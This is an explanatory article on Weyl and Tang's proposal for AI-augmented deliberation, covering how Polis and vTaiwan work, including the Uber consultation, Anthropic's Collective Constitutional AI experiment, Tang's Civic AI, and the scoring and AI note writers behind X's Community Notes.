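# Augmented Deliberation: Weyl and Tang's Proposal for Using AI to Scale Human Deliberation

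## What Weyl and Tang propose

Augmented deliberation is a proposal for using software and AI to help very large groups deliberate, that is, exchange reasons and perhaps change their views before anyone makes a decision. The software helps people hear one another, but people still make the decision. E. Glen Weyl, a political economist and technologist, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, describe the idea in *Augmented Deliberation*, a chapter of *Plurality* (2024), which they wrote with a community of contributors. They drafted the book openly on GitHub, a website for shared work on code and text, and released it into the public domain. Volunteers have translated it into more than a dozen languages. *Plurality* argues that technology can help people work together across social differences, and that this offers a middle course between techno-libertarianism and centralised governance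 of AI.

### Why listening is the bottleneck

Conversation in person is rich because people can interrupt one another and read faces, but only a few can take part. Writing loses most of that richness but carries across distances and centuries. Print and the internet have made it ever cheaper for one statement to reach a great many people. Broad listening, Weyl and Tang's term for one person or institution taking in the views of very many people, remains slow and expensive. To explain why, they quote the economist Herbert Simon's remark that a wealth of information "creates a poverty of attention".

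From this they derive a trade-off between the diversity of a conversation and its "bandwidth", roughly the depth and efficiency of the exchange. When people have different languages, habits of talk and assumptions, their discussion becomes long and costly and may never reach a result. If it is sped up, those who do not share the dominant way of speaking drop out. Since nobody in a large group can hear everybody at length, some members have to represent the rest.

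The older ways around the problem all involve choosing those stand-ins. Election brings broad participation and legitimacy, but it is rigid and expensive. Sortition, or choice by lot, is cheap, flexible and reasonably legitimate, and citizens' councils on contentious policies often use it. However, the people chosen usually need outside experts, and everyone else is left out. Under administration, the normal practice in companies, a manager or bureaucracy appoints people for their merit or to represent some constituency. This secures expertise at low cost but gives the people left out little reason to accept the outcome. All three methods limit how many people take part in the conversation, whereas Weyl and Tang want to increase the number it can include.

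### From working tools to speculation

Some of what Weyl and Tang propose already worked in 2024, including collective response systems. In these systems, participants write short statements and vote on one another's statements instead of replying to them. The software then shows which statements win approval across groups that otherwise disagree. The leading example is Polis, an open-source program used in Taiwan's vTaiwan consultations.

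Cortico, a civil-society organisation that works with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts instead with small groups who talk in person and record what they say. Its platform, Fora, keeps the recordings private and uses language-processing software to find themes across many conversations. With the speakers' permission, community members share selected highlights with officials. Cortico used the technology to inform Boston's 2021 mayoral election. Weyl and Tang value the slowness of this process because gathering long conversations in neglected communities gives the result a legitimacy that quicker methods lack.

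A social media feed normally ranks posts by each user's predicted engagement. A bridging algorithm ranks them by how much approval they get across groups that usually disagree. By 2024, X already used one for Community Notes, the short corrections that users attach to misleading posts. Weyl and Tang imagine extending this approach to the whole feed. The platform would map many communities instead of placing everyone on a single spectrum of opinion, and it would show a reader which posts bridge divides within her congregation, town or party.

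Weyl and Tang then turn to language models, AI systems that read and write text. Talk to the City, a project of the AI Objectives Institute, had already replaced the list of statements describing a group's views with a chatbot that readers can question. Weyl and Tang also cite a 2023 experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, in which a model made real-time suggestions to people in online political conversations and the quality of the conversations improved. Their larger hope is that participants will soon express themselves freely, at whatever length they like, while a model condenses the conversation so that others can follow and join it. The model could also look for rough consensus in what people say, whereas Polis uses only their votes. Argyle's experiment is only indirect evidence for this larger hope, because it tested a way of helping people talk to each other.

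After that, the chapter is mostly conjecture and repeatedly uses the phrase "one can imagine". With a good enough map of people's ties and affiliations, an organiser could compare every possible committee by how well it represents the person it represents worst, and pick the one that does best. Weyl and Tang do not say how to measure this, so it is more a research direction than a method. A model trained on a community's writings could represent that community in the debate, another could represent a river or a forest using scientific measurements, and a third could represent future generations. Only a few experiments of this kind existed, including a Danish party with an AI programme that artists founded in 2022.

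### What AI may do, and what the authors concede

Weyl and Tang divide the roles of people and AI more by example than by rule. AI may sort votes, translate, summarize, suggest wording and point out possible agreement. It may also speak for a group, but they describe such a model as a possible "aid, complement or check" on a human representative. This division is harder to maintain in one passage, where they suggest that models representing different parties might, "for better or worse", deliberate among themselves faster than most humans can follow and then send summaries back. People who approved such a summary would still be making the decision, but only in a limited sense, because they could not have followed the debate.

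Weyl and Tang's most serious concession is that deliberation is harder to check than voting, where anyone can write down the rule and verify the count. Nobody can fully describe how a conversation turns inputs into outputs, whether people or machines conduct it, so the public may refuse to treat the result as a basis for common action. People also have limited practical ability to audit more capable models. Weyl and Tang therefore expect deliberation to need checks from voting and other more transparent systems "for a long time to come". How well these checks work depends on the institutions that apply them, and Weinberg (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-augmented deliberation well.

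Talking is also slow, especially between socially distant people, and many decisions can't wait for it. Simulating part of the discussion with a language model would save time but make the transparency problem worse. Models that follow instructions blindly may censor some perspectives. Weyl and Tang call for models that offer a range of reasonable responses and accurately match the views of particular populations, but they don't say how to achieve this. They also acknowledge that words capture very little of human experience and that people probably form deeper bonds by acting together than by talking.

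Their last reservation is that a society that only looked for consensus would lose the conflict that gives later deliberations something to work on. They think the tools can help with this. People whose votes put them in the same opinion group may find one another and organise. A consensus position with varied supporters will also attract varied opponents, so the next dispute may divide people along different lines. The idea is attractive, but they give no example of it happening.

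### Steering AI with the same tools

Weyl and Tang also want the public to use these tools on AI. The fullest trial so far is Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, called the constitution. A grader model selects which of two responses to a prompt better fits a principle, and training steers the main model towards the selected responses. Anthropic's employees had chosen the principles, and in *Collective Constitutional AI*, its October 2023 account of the experiment, the company acknowledged "the outsized role we as developers play in selecting these values".

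Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in a paper with the same main title. They recruited 1,002 US adults, a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography, except that all had some familiarity with generative AI. Participants used a modified version of Polis that opened with 21 example statements and required them to cast 30 votes before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP acted as convener, the body that sets up a consultation and decides which statements to admit. It removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse, and statements it judged irrelevant or technically infeasible, leaving 275.

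The votes divided the participants into two opinion groups. For each statement *s* the researchers multiplied together the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group agrees with it, a score that they call group-aware consensus:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

A statement supported by 95 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other scores only 0.475. The cut-off was 0.723, which requires about 85 per cent agreement in both groups. The researchers arrived at this figure by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and accepting the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number. They matched the number because they thought training was more likely to succeed with a constitution of familiar size, not for democratic reasons.

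*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contains the objection that this process is a kind of majority rule. That seems too hasty as a description of the arithmetic, since the larger group could not pass a statement alone. But the objection still applies in part, because a minority too small or too scattered to be identified as an opinion group makes up at most a few percentage points of the vote within other groups.

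About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. The opinion groups split over two of the statements that failed, one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The procedure thus left out a question on which a developer might particularly want the public's guidance.

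The researchers then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The two scored within half a point of each other on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The clearest gain was on a standard test of social bias, where the model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories. On harmlessness, raters preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution by 22 Elo points, which on the usual scale means it won about 53 of every 100 comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant, whereas Anthropic had reported no significant difference. Oddly, the model with the public constitution gave answers to opinion-poll questions that were two to three points less representative of Americans in every political group. This is probably because it more often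 declined to give an opinion, which may well be what a public that asks for an impartial chatbot wants.

These tests do not establish that the model follows its constitution. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of adherence, and *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and evaluating such constitutions, still lists adherence to specific principles as uninvestigated. The participants also did not deliberate much in the ordinary sense, because they voted and added statements without having to respond to one another's reasons.

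Weyl and Tang make a stronger claim about a commercial product. They write that Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, "sourced the constitution used to steer model behavior using Polis". Anthropic's model card, *The Claude 3 Model Family*, contradicts this. Most of the principles were ones that Anthropic had published in May 2023. The public process did affect a widely used system, but it added only one principle, which instructs the model to be understanding of, and accessible to, people with disabilities.

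Anthropic has since moved away from lists of principles. In January 2026 it published a long constitution that explains its reasons to the model, because it believes a model needs to understand why it should behave in a certain way. Anthropic sought feedback on the text from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but its announcement mentions no public vote. The new format also makes the results of such a vote harder to use, because one-line statements are much harder to fit into an extended argument than into a list. The company now consults more widely than before, though it still decides the constitution's wording. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, published in May 2026, describes its dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic has also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they want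 from AI, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report*.

OpenAI worked with CIP on a grant programme for "democratic inputs to AI". In January 2024, OpenAI was forming a "Collective Alignment Team" to use such inputs in steering its models. Weyl and Tang credit the programme with greatly accelerating research, but they don't name any change to an OpenAI model that resulted from it.

### Tang's Civic AI

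Tang's later work moves the public's influence from the training of a large model to the places where people use AI. In *6-Pack of Care*, a project at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tang and Green propose many small systems that a community can own, inspect, correct and switch off. They call each local steward a Kami, "a spirit of place", and imagine it at work in a neighbourhood, a school or a trade union. The six "packs" are design principles that draw on care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy concerned with how people meet one another's needs. In practice they concern institutional questions, such as who answers for a failure, whether the people affected can force a repair, and whether the system will shut down when it should. Tang and Green call the approach "alignment-by-process" and hold that engineers cannot permanently settle alignment, the effort to make AI act in line with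 human values, so people must maintain it in public through an accountable procedure.

Tang spent much of 2026 arguing for this in public. In an August talk, archived publicly on SayIt as *2026-08-29 Platform Originals* (2026), Tang described the work as "reverse alignment", meaning that people and communities should keep the ability to understand, question, modify, repair and leave the AI systems around them. In September Tang told a Japanese television programme that growing AI capability is good in itself, and that the real question is whether society's capacity to check for damage can keep pace. According to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang wants to accelerate safe uses such as translation and give them the computing power that would otherwise go into poorly understood areas. In November Tang returned to the subject of online debate in *AI Referees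 Can Help* (2026), suggesting that public AI referees could turn arguments away from whose side someone is on and towards what is actually happening.

Tang and Green write that Civic AI "complements frontier alignment", meaning work on the values and behaviour of the most capable models, and "does not replace it". It also does not solve the problem of controlling such a model from the inside. It governs the care homes, classrooms, councils and deliberation platforms where AI systems already operate. Tang and Green add that even there, keeping a system local does not prove that the community controls it.

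## Polis and vTaiwan: finding shared ground from votes

Polis turns participants' votes into a map of who agrees with whom and a list of shared statements. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, who have developed the software since 2012, explain its method in *Polis* (2021). The software ignores the wording of the statements, so it worked in Traditional Chinese without changes, but people had to interpret the text themselves until language models could help.

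### From votes to a map

The convener writes a short prompt and a first batch of statements so the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements, but they can't reply to others. Tang told MIT Technology Review that without replies, trolls have much less motivation to troll. Under strict moderation, a new statement appears only after the convener accepts it. Otherwise it appears immediately, and the convener can remove it later.

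Few people vote on everything in a large conversation, so the software has to choose which statement comes next. It draws one at random, giving each statement *s* a weight that depends on the *N* votes it has received so far:

priority(*s*) = [P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − *N*/5))]²

The first two terms favour statements that people tend to agree with and rarely vote "pass" on. E, the statement's extremity, is larger for statements that separate participants clearly, because votes on these help the software to place a newcomer on the map. The last term raises the priority of new statements. It equals 9 before anyone has voted, 3 after ten votes and little more than 1 after thirty. Squaring the result widens these differences.

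The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree counts as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. The software replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement, and leaves out anyone who cast fewer than seven votes. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then finds the two combinations of statements that capture the most variation in the votes, and these become the axes of the map. The filled-in averages pull people who voted on few statements towards the centre, so the software moves them back outwards by a factor that grows with the share of statements they have not voted on.

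The software finds opinion groups on this map using k-means clustering. This method places a chosen number of centre points, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its participants, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle. The software tries two to five groups and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated clusters. A new number must come out best four times in a row before it replaces the old one, so the display doesn't change constantly.

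### How the software scores agreement

Polis shows which statements are typical of each group by comparing the share of the group that agrees with the share of everyone else that agrees. If no agreement sets the group apart, it looks for typical disagreements instead. To find common ground, it uses group-aware consensus, also called group-informed consensus, the score that selected the public's principles in Anthropic's experiment:

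GAC(*s*) = product over all groups of (agrees in the group + 1) / (votes in the group + 2)

The added 1 and 2 set each group's estimate at one half until its members vote. Suppose a conversation has a group of 60 people and a group of 40, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agrees in group of 60 | Agrees in group of 40 | Total agrees | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
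| X | 58 | 10 | 68 | 59/62 × 11/42 | 0.25 |
| Y | 40 | 26 | 66 | 41/62 × 27/42 | 0.43 |

X has more supporters, but Y ranks first because it has a majority in both groups.

A statement that nobody has voted on scores 0.25, the same as X, so a convener has to check how many votes a score is based on. The score also falls as the number of groups rises. A statement with 80 per cent support in every group scores about 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.33 if there are five.

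### The Uber consultation

Taiwan's government turned to these methods after the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when protesters occupied parliament. It asked g0v, a network of civic-minded programmers, for a way to listen to the public on a national scale, according to *vTaiwan*, a case study by The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis. The result was vTaiwan, which combines online consultation with in-person meetings. Its best-known case was about Uber, whose drivers were carrying paying passengers in private cars while the transport ministry fined the company.

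The online stage ran from 17 July to 15 August 2015. The organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers through their own networks and bought Facebook advertisements to reach people of different regions and genders. Small and colleagues report that close to 2,000 people took part and that 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, which left 98. Of the participants, 1,238 voted at least seven times. Uber, which published its own analysis of the data, counted more than 30,000 interactions, presumably mostly votes. Other accounts give higher attendance, such as the 4,500 people reported by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. The software did not yet weight the order of statements, so the routing formula was not used.

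The votes produced one group that favoured Uber and one that opposed it. Yet 92 per cent of 555 voters agreed that private cars carrying passengers should have passenger liability insurance. Of 233 voters, 95 per cent wanted the government to respond to Uber by improving the supervision and rating of taxis, so that taxi drivers and passengers could enjoy the same quality of service. Opinion was much more divided on whether Uber's existing safeguards were enough to let it operate. Of those who had used Uber, 81 per cent thought so, compared with 34 per cent of those who had not. These figures come from an interested party, but Small and colleagues also found broad support for insurance and fair regulation in both groups.

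The statement about taxis had the highest agreement of any that Uber listed, but fewer than half as many people voted on it as on the one about insurance. It may have been added late, since early participants do not see later statements unless they come back.

*Sorting a Public?*, a critical study of the same consultation, argues that the algorithm forced people into a pro-Uber or an anti-Uber camp when their comments suggested more nuanced positions. Figures from Small and colleagues partly support this. The first axis of the map captured 22 per cent of the variation in the votes and the second only 6.2 per cent, so the map left out more than 70 per cent. It showed the main disagreement but was a poor guide to what else the participants thought. The list of shared statements recovered some of the missing detail by showing that people in both camps wanted some kind of regulation.

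On 27 August the parties met in public, with the shared statements as their agenda. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* records what each offered. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to obtain professional licences and register as taxi operators, and to review its insurance with the transport minister. A taxi drivers' association was willing to work with Uber's taxi service on terms acceptable to both. Taiwan Taxi Fleet, Taipei's largest taxi operator, promised better service in return for prices that could vary with demand.

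The government agreed on 23 May 2016 to ratify the points of consensus. From that July, taxis no longer had to be yellow, and high-end services could operate through apps if they did not undercut existing fares. The dispute over private cars continued, with further fines, and in November Uber appealed to President Tsai Ing-wen (Toh, 2016, *Uber Says Taiwan Should Let the People Decide Whether It Can Stay*). According to the *調查報告* (investigation report) of the Control Yuan, Taiwan's state watchdog, Uber stopped working with private cars in February 2017 and returned on 13 April in partnership with car-rental companies. Tang later described Uber as a fully registered taxi fleet that never undercuts the meter.

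The eventual rules resemble what the two groups had agreed on, but almost two years of fines and bargaining came in between, so it is hard to say how much the consultation contributed. Its clearest achievement was getting rivals to make specific commitments in public, on an agenda that none of them had written alone.

### What became of vTaiwan

vTaiwan had dealt with only a couple of dozen bills when Horton (2018), in *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws*, described it. vTaiwan's *Where do we go as a society?*, a web page last updated in December 2023, puts the total at more than 28 cases and adds that 80 per cent of them led to "some decisive government action". That would be at least 22 cases, among them a law that lets financial technology companies run supervised experiments. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*,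 credit the process with 200,000 participants and contributions to 26 pieces of legislation. On either count, most of the activity belongs to the early years.

Bertelsmann Stiftung gives several reasons for vTaiwan's limited use. The demanding stages of taking part favour educated people comfortable with technology, so the process now mainly deals with digital policy. Its organisers have also struggled to combine an open, flexible process with clear rules. Meanwhile, the government built Join, an official platform where petitions can set the agenda. The Computational Democracy Project reports that more than half of Taiwan's population has used Join.

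Critics object that the government was free to ignore the results, and Horton reports that no law required it to follow them. The Computational Democracy Project describes participation by staff of the relevant agencies as mandatory, but those staff did not have to agree with the results. The government could also refuse to put an issue on vTaiwan. This makes the 80 per cent figure less impressive than it looks, because ministries were more likely to accept a consultation on matters where they already meant to act. Still, Beth Noveck, who directed a research centre on participatory government at New York University, told Horton that most such projects are not binding and that Taiwan's was "far more institutionalized" than others.

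vTaiwan survives on a smaller scale, with volunteers who hold weekly online meetings. In 2023 it took part in OpenAI's programme on democratic inputs. In December 2024 it consulted the public on Taiwan's proposed basic law on AI, and 104 people voted on Polis, about a twentieth of the number in the Uber case.

### What happens in other Polis conversations

Advocates cite the Uber consultation more than any other, so it may not be typical. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) collected data on 271 Polis conversations worldwide and analysed the 119 with clean records and enough voters. The median participant's first session lasted about four minutes and included 28 votes. Only 8.5 per cent came back after a break of an hour or more. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since Polis recognises people by a browser cookie and counts anyone who switches devices as new.

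Conveners have considerable influence over what these participants see. The median convener wrote 23 statements before voting began. Of the votes on these opening statements, 29 per cent were disagreements, compared with 17 per cent for participants' statements. Since divisive statements separate people the most on the map, the convener's choices probably have a disproportionate effect on how participants are grouped.

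Conveners also rejected about 45 per cent of submitted statements, although a few very large conversations account for much of that total. When participants voted on a statement that was later rejected, they passed unusually often but did not disagree significantly more. This suggests that conveners were mostly removing confusing or irrelevant statements, not unpopular ones. The voting data provide no evidence about statements that conveners rejected before anyone else could see them.

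The routing formula also affects exposure. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement everyone agreed with gets 121 times the weight of one everyone disagreed with, if both are equally extreme. After thirty votes the ratio is 961, although the unanimously popular statement gets less than four times the weight of an evenly divided one. The imbalance is still a problem for an unpopular minority view, which may reach few of the people who would have supported it if its first few readers happen to disagree.

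From March 2025 to July 2026, a software error switched off this weighting, so every statement had the same priority. Conveners who used the standard software in that period got a different procedure from the one documented. Equal exposure treats minority statements more fairly, so the results are not necessarily worse, but it also takes up participants' time with statements that reveal little. Gelauff points out that the error created a natural experiment. Across his sample, 82 per cent of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement, and a comparison with conversations from the affected period could show how much of this is due to the weighting.

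The number of opinion groups is less reliable than reports usually imply. Polis starts each recalculation from the previous result, so the final grouping depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff clustered the final votes afresh, he found the same number of groups as Polis in 70 of 112 conversations, more in 33, and fewer in nine. He does not claim that his numbers are more correct, but the number of groups matters because group-aware consensus multiplies levels of agreement across groups, so an additional group can change which statements count as shared. Polis also never tests whether a single group would fit best, so a report of two groups is weak evidence that the public is divided. Gelauff advises conveners to run their own analysis after voting closes.

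### Whose views the results represent

People choose whether to join a Polis conversation, so those who do may differ from those who don't. Small and colleagues compare the number of participants in the Uber case with that of an ordinary opinion poll, but even a large sample of volunteers can be unrepresentative. According to the consultation's web page, reproduced in *UberX 自用車載客*, the system was meant to find diverse groups and the opinions they shared, not to count heads.

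That answer is partly convincing. When vTaiwan later consulted on Airbnb, the company emailed its Taiwanese members asking for their support, and participation rose roughly tenfold. Such a campaign would decide a simple vote. Under group-aware consensus, extra supporters in one group cannot raise the level of agreement in another. However, many similar votes can change how the groups are drawn, and people who never take part belong to no group. vTaiwan tried to limit this second problem by choosing issues that mainly concerned internet users.

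The summary may leave out even some of the people who vote. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) gives the example of a conversation in which 51 per cent of participants support one set of statements and 49 per cent support another. A list of the most popular statements would contain only the first set. Polis also displays typical statements for each group, but this does not guarantee representation in any rigorous sense.

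*The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024) reports a randomised trial, with a nationally representative sample, that compared the Polis summary with two alternatives. One used computational social choice, the mathematical study of voting rules, and aimed to represent all perspectives. The other used argumentation theory and aimed to avoid contradictions within each perspective. Participants consistently felt that the social-choice summary represented their concerns better than the Polis summary did. This is good evidence against relying on the Polis summary alone, though a summary can make people feel represented without finding common ground, or the reverse. Venkat adds that the social-choice method needs more theoretical work before it is ready for real consultations.

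### Polling or deliberation

Because participants exchange so few reasons, the online stage looks more like an opinion poll to which respondents can add questions than like deliberation. Defenders reply that participants influence one another indirectly. They see where the groups disagree and write statements that both sides might accept, so later statements tend to be more conciliatory. Gelauff's figures make it doubtful that many people do this. Most participants left within minutes and did not return, and only about 16 per cent wrote a statement. Any improvement in the statements over a month probably comes in large part from new people writing better ones, so it does not show that earlier participants have changed their minds. Small and colleagues also note that nobody has measured how seeing the map affects what people do.

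A better reply is that Polis is only the first stage. In the Uber case, the shared statements set the agenda for a meeting where the parties questioned one another and made concessions. The consultation on AI law followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. After the online vote, 44 people met for a workshop, discussed the statements that had divided participants, and voted again so the organisers could see whether opinions had shifted. This answers the objection for vTaiwan, but not for a convener who publishes the map without holding a meeting afterwards.

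It also limits what Polis contributes to Weyl and Tang's aim of larger conversations, because in both consultations only the few people who attended a meeting exchanged reasons with each other. Thousands of people could help decide what that meeting would discuss, which is more than most public hearings allow.

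## Community Notes: ranking by agreement across divides

Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter) uses agreement across divides to decide which corrections the public sees, whereas Polis can set an agenda. Community Notes is the largest use of a bridging algorithm so far. According to Plurality, hundreds of millions of people saw its notes each week in 2024.

Any bridging algorithm needs a record of who approved what and a way to tell which people usually disagree. Its designers can ask people about their politics or sort them into groups by their votes, as Polis does. Community Notes instead gives each rater a position on a continuous scale, so it needs no groups.

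### How a note reaches the public

Twitter (now X) began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Any user can request a note on a post that seems misleading. Volunteers called contributors write notes and rate one another's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X publishes a note directly below the post if "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Until then, only contributors can see it. In practice a note needs about ten ratings to succeed, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), an account by the company's own team. X labels an undecided note "needs more ratings", even if it already has plenty and the raters disagree.

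The scoring model comes from Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who developed it at Twitter. It predicts every rating, with helpful as 1 and not helpful as 0:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's position × note's position)

The software chooses the values of these terms that best reproduce the actual ratings, without using any data on raters' politics. Raters who like the same notes end up on the same side of the scale, and in practice the two sides usually correspond to the political left and right. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the last term is positive and the predicted rating rises. The quality term captures the approval that viewpoint and leniency cannot explain. Its name overstates what it measures, because the formula does not check facts. X shows a note if its quality term is at least 0.40.

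Suppose 80 raters are at +1 and 20 are at −1, none is unusually lenient, and the overall mean is 0.2. Everyone at +1 rates Note A helpful, and everyone at −1 rates it not helpful. Seven in ten raters on each side rate Note B helpful.

| Note | Average at +1 | Average at −1 | Overall average | Position | Quality | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

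For Note A, the two sides give the equations 0.2 + quality + position = 1 and 0.2 + quality − position = 0. Adding them gives a quality of 0.3, so A fails even though it has more supporters than B.

The relative size of the two sides doesn't matter here, so Note A would still fail with 8,000 supporters at +1. It would pass if four of its 20 opponents changed their minds, because its quality would then reach 0.4. A side can therefore block a popular note only if most of its members reject it, but in that case 17 opponents can block a note that 83 people support.

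The real system also uses regularisation, a penalty on large values that stops the software from reading too much into a few ratings. It minimises this total:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (mean² + leniency² + quality²) + 0.03 × (rater's position² + note's position²)

Because the penalty on quality is five times the penalty on position, the software attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before it credits a note with quality. It then repeats the calculation without unreliable raters, including those whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66 per cent of the time. In the 2022 version, such filters removed about half the raters. They exclude careless and hostile people, but also some who sincerely and persistently disagree with the consensus. Wojcik and colleagues accepted this strictness because they considered it worse to publish a bad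 note than to miss a good one.

### What published notes achieve

Once public, notes seem to reduce agreement with misleading claims. In April 2022 Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 15,935 Twitter users, showing some a misleading post alone and others the same post with a note. Notes that the algorithm scored highly made people about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the post's claim, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. An earlier survey had found a 41 per cent effect, but that figure is probably too high because the team had used the same survey to choose among several algorithms. The notes did not significantly change whether people called the post accurate. Wojcik and colleagues speculate that some readers accept the correction but still feel that the post expresses a larger truth.

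Twitter also ran an experiment on its own site. Users randomly assigned to see notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or repost the posts with notes.

Later research supports this. Miller and colleagues cite Allen and colleagues, who found that 97 per cent of the notes they examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Slaughter and colleagues measured a 46 per cent drop in reposts after a note appeared, and Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62 per cent on average and roughly double the odds that users delete them. The accuracy figure concerns a subject with extensive medical evidence, so it may not hold for politics. Notes also can't undo reposts made before they appear.

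### Notes that never appear

Most notes never reach the public. Among human-written notes that had at least ten ratings or a definite result, Miller and colleagues found that 10.4 per cent were classed as helpful and 9.0 per cent as not helpful. The rest remained undecided.

The low success rate matters because many accurate notes fail too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that X never showed 74 per cent of the accurate notes on misinformation about the 2024 US election (CCDH, 2024). Poynter (2024), a journalism institute, reported that contributors wrote about 15,000 notes on all subjects in the three days before the vote, and that fewer than 6 per cent became helpful notes.

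A case from June 2026 shows how this can happen. During the count in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, an automated news feed added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates, then added the votes for another group a minute later. Spencer Pratt, a conservative challenger, was in the second group and received 21,870 votes across the two updates. Someone took a screenshot between the updates, and posts spread on X claiming that Pratt had won none of the 24,000 votes. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) reports 60 notes on 29 of these posts, which had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly rejected the claim, many citing the county's results, but X showed none of them. Nearly all had enough ratings, but the raters disagreed.

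DiResta concludes that partisan disagreement can block a basic fact-check. This is plausible given the scoring model, since a note that one side almost unanimously rejects is in the same position as Note A. DiResta thinks Community Notes works much better on scams, miracle cures and AI-generated images, where the falsehood isn't tied to a political side.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, found a similar pattern before the midterm elections of November 2026. It collected posts on X that made false claims about the elections, and 93.1 per cent had no note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that only 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of nearly 190. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that the posts spreading 23 of the 27 claims in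 the sample had no notes.

NewsGuard's result is compatible with the 97 per cent accuracy that Allen and colleagues found. They measured how many notes were right, whereas NewsGuard measured how many false posts had a note. A system built to avoid publishing bad notes can publish accurate ones and still leave many false posts without a note. NewsGuard's figure also combines posts on which raters deadlocked with any on which nobody wrote a note, and having more writers would help only with the second group.

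Delay is a further weakness. X sorts posts that may need a note into feeds, and the median post is about ten hours old when it reaches the feed with the strongest demand. Even an unpublished note can do harm, because contributors can see and copy it. Columbia Journalism Review describes an incorrect proposed note about an MSNBC video of a protest. A screenshot of the note spread before contributors had finished rating it, and the note led to public accusations that the channel had manipulated its footage. Organised groups could also exploit the scoring by coordinating their ratings, though the filters on raters make this harder.

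These limits now matter beyond X. Meta ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025, and in September 2026 it began testing its own Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries. Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, said that notes were not an adequate replacement for fact-checking. DiResta also supports notes as a complement to fact-checking, and points out that they usually cite professional fact-checkers. Replacing fact-checkers with notes may therefore weaken the notes too.

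### AI writers, human raters

On 2 September 2025, X admitted the first AI writer through a public interface open to outside developers. A new AI writer's 50 most recent notes must pass automatic checks for working links, abuse, and whether they address the post's claims without adding opinion. After that, its daily quota depends on human ratings. X subtracts the number of its notes rated unhelpful from the number rated helpful, then divides by its total number of notes. A result of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500.

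The most productive AI writer is X's own "Community Writer", which Miller and colleagues describe. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note, and it discards 83 per cent of posts in the largest feed. Two versions of Grok, the company's language model, then research the remaining posts and draft notes. One version has had extra training on what people previously found helpful. Other models reject weak drafts. After the system submits a note, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

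In June 2026 the Community Writer proposed 41 per cent of all notes and produced 52 per cent of helpful notes, while using only 22 per cent of contributors' ratings. By September 2026, X was publishing 86 per cent more helpful notes a day than just before AI writers arrived. Miller and colleagues describe the AI notes as an addition to human work, because nobody had proposed a human-written note for 42 per cent of the posts with a helpful note. But they also suggest that people saw the AI note, found it good enough and did not write their own. If so, some of those posts would have had a human note anyway, and the 42 per cent overstates what AI added.

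NewsGuard's finding came after this growth, so more notes have not solved the problem with elections. AI wrote 13 of the notes on the Los Angeles rumour without human help, and they failed like the others. Since the Community Writer selects posts that are likely to get a helpful note, it probably also selects fewer posts on subjects where raters deadlock.

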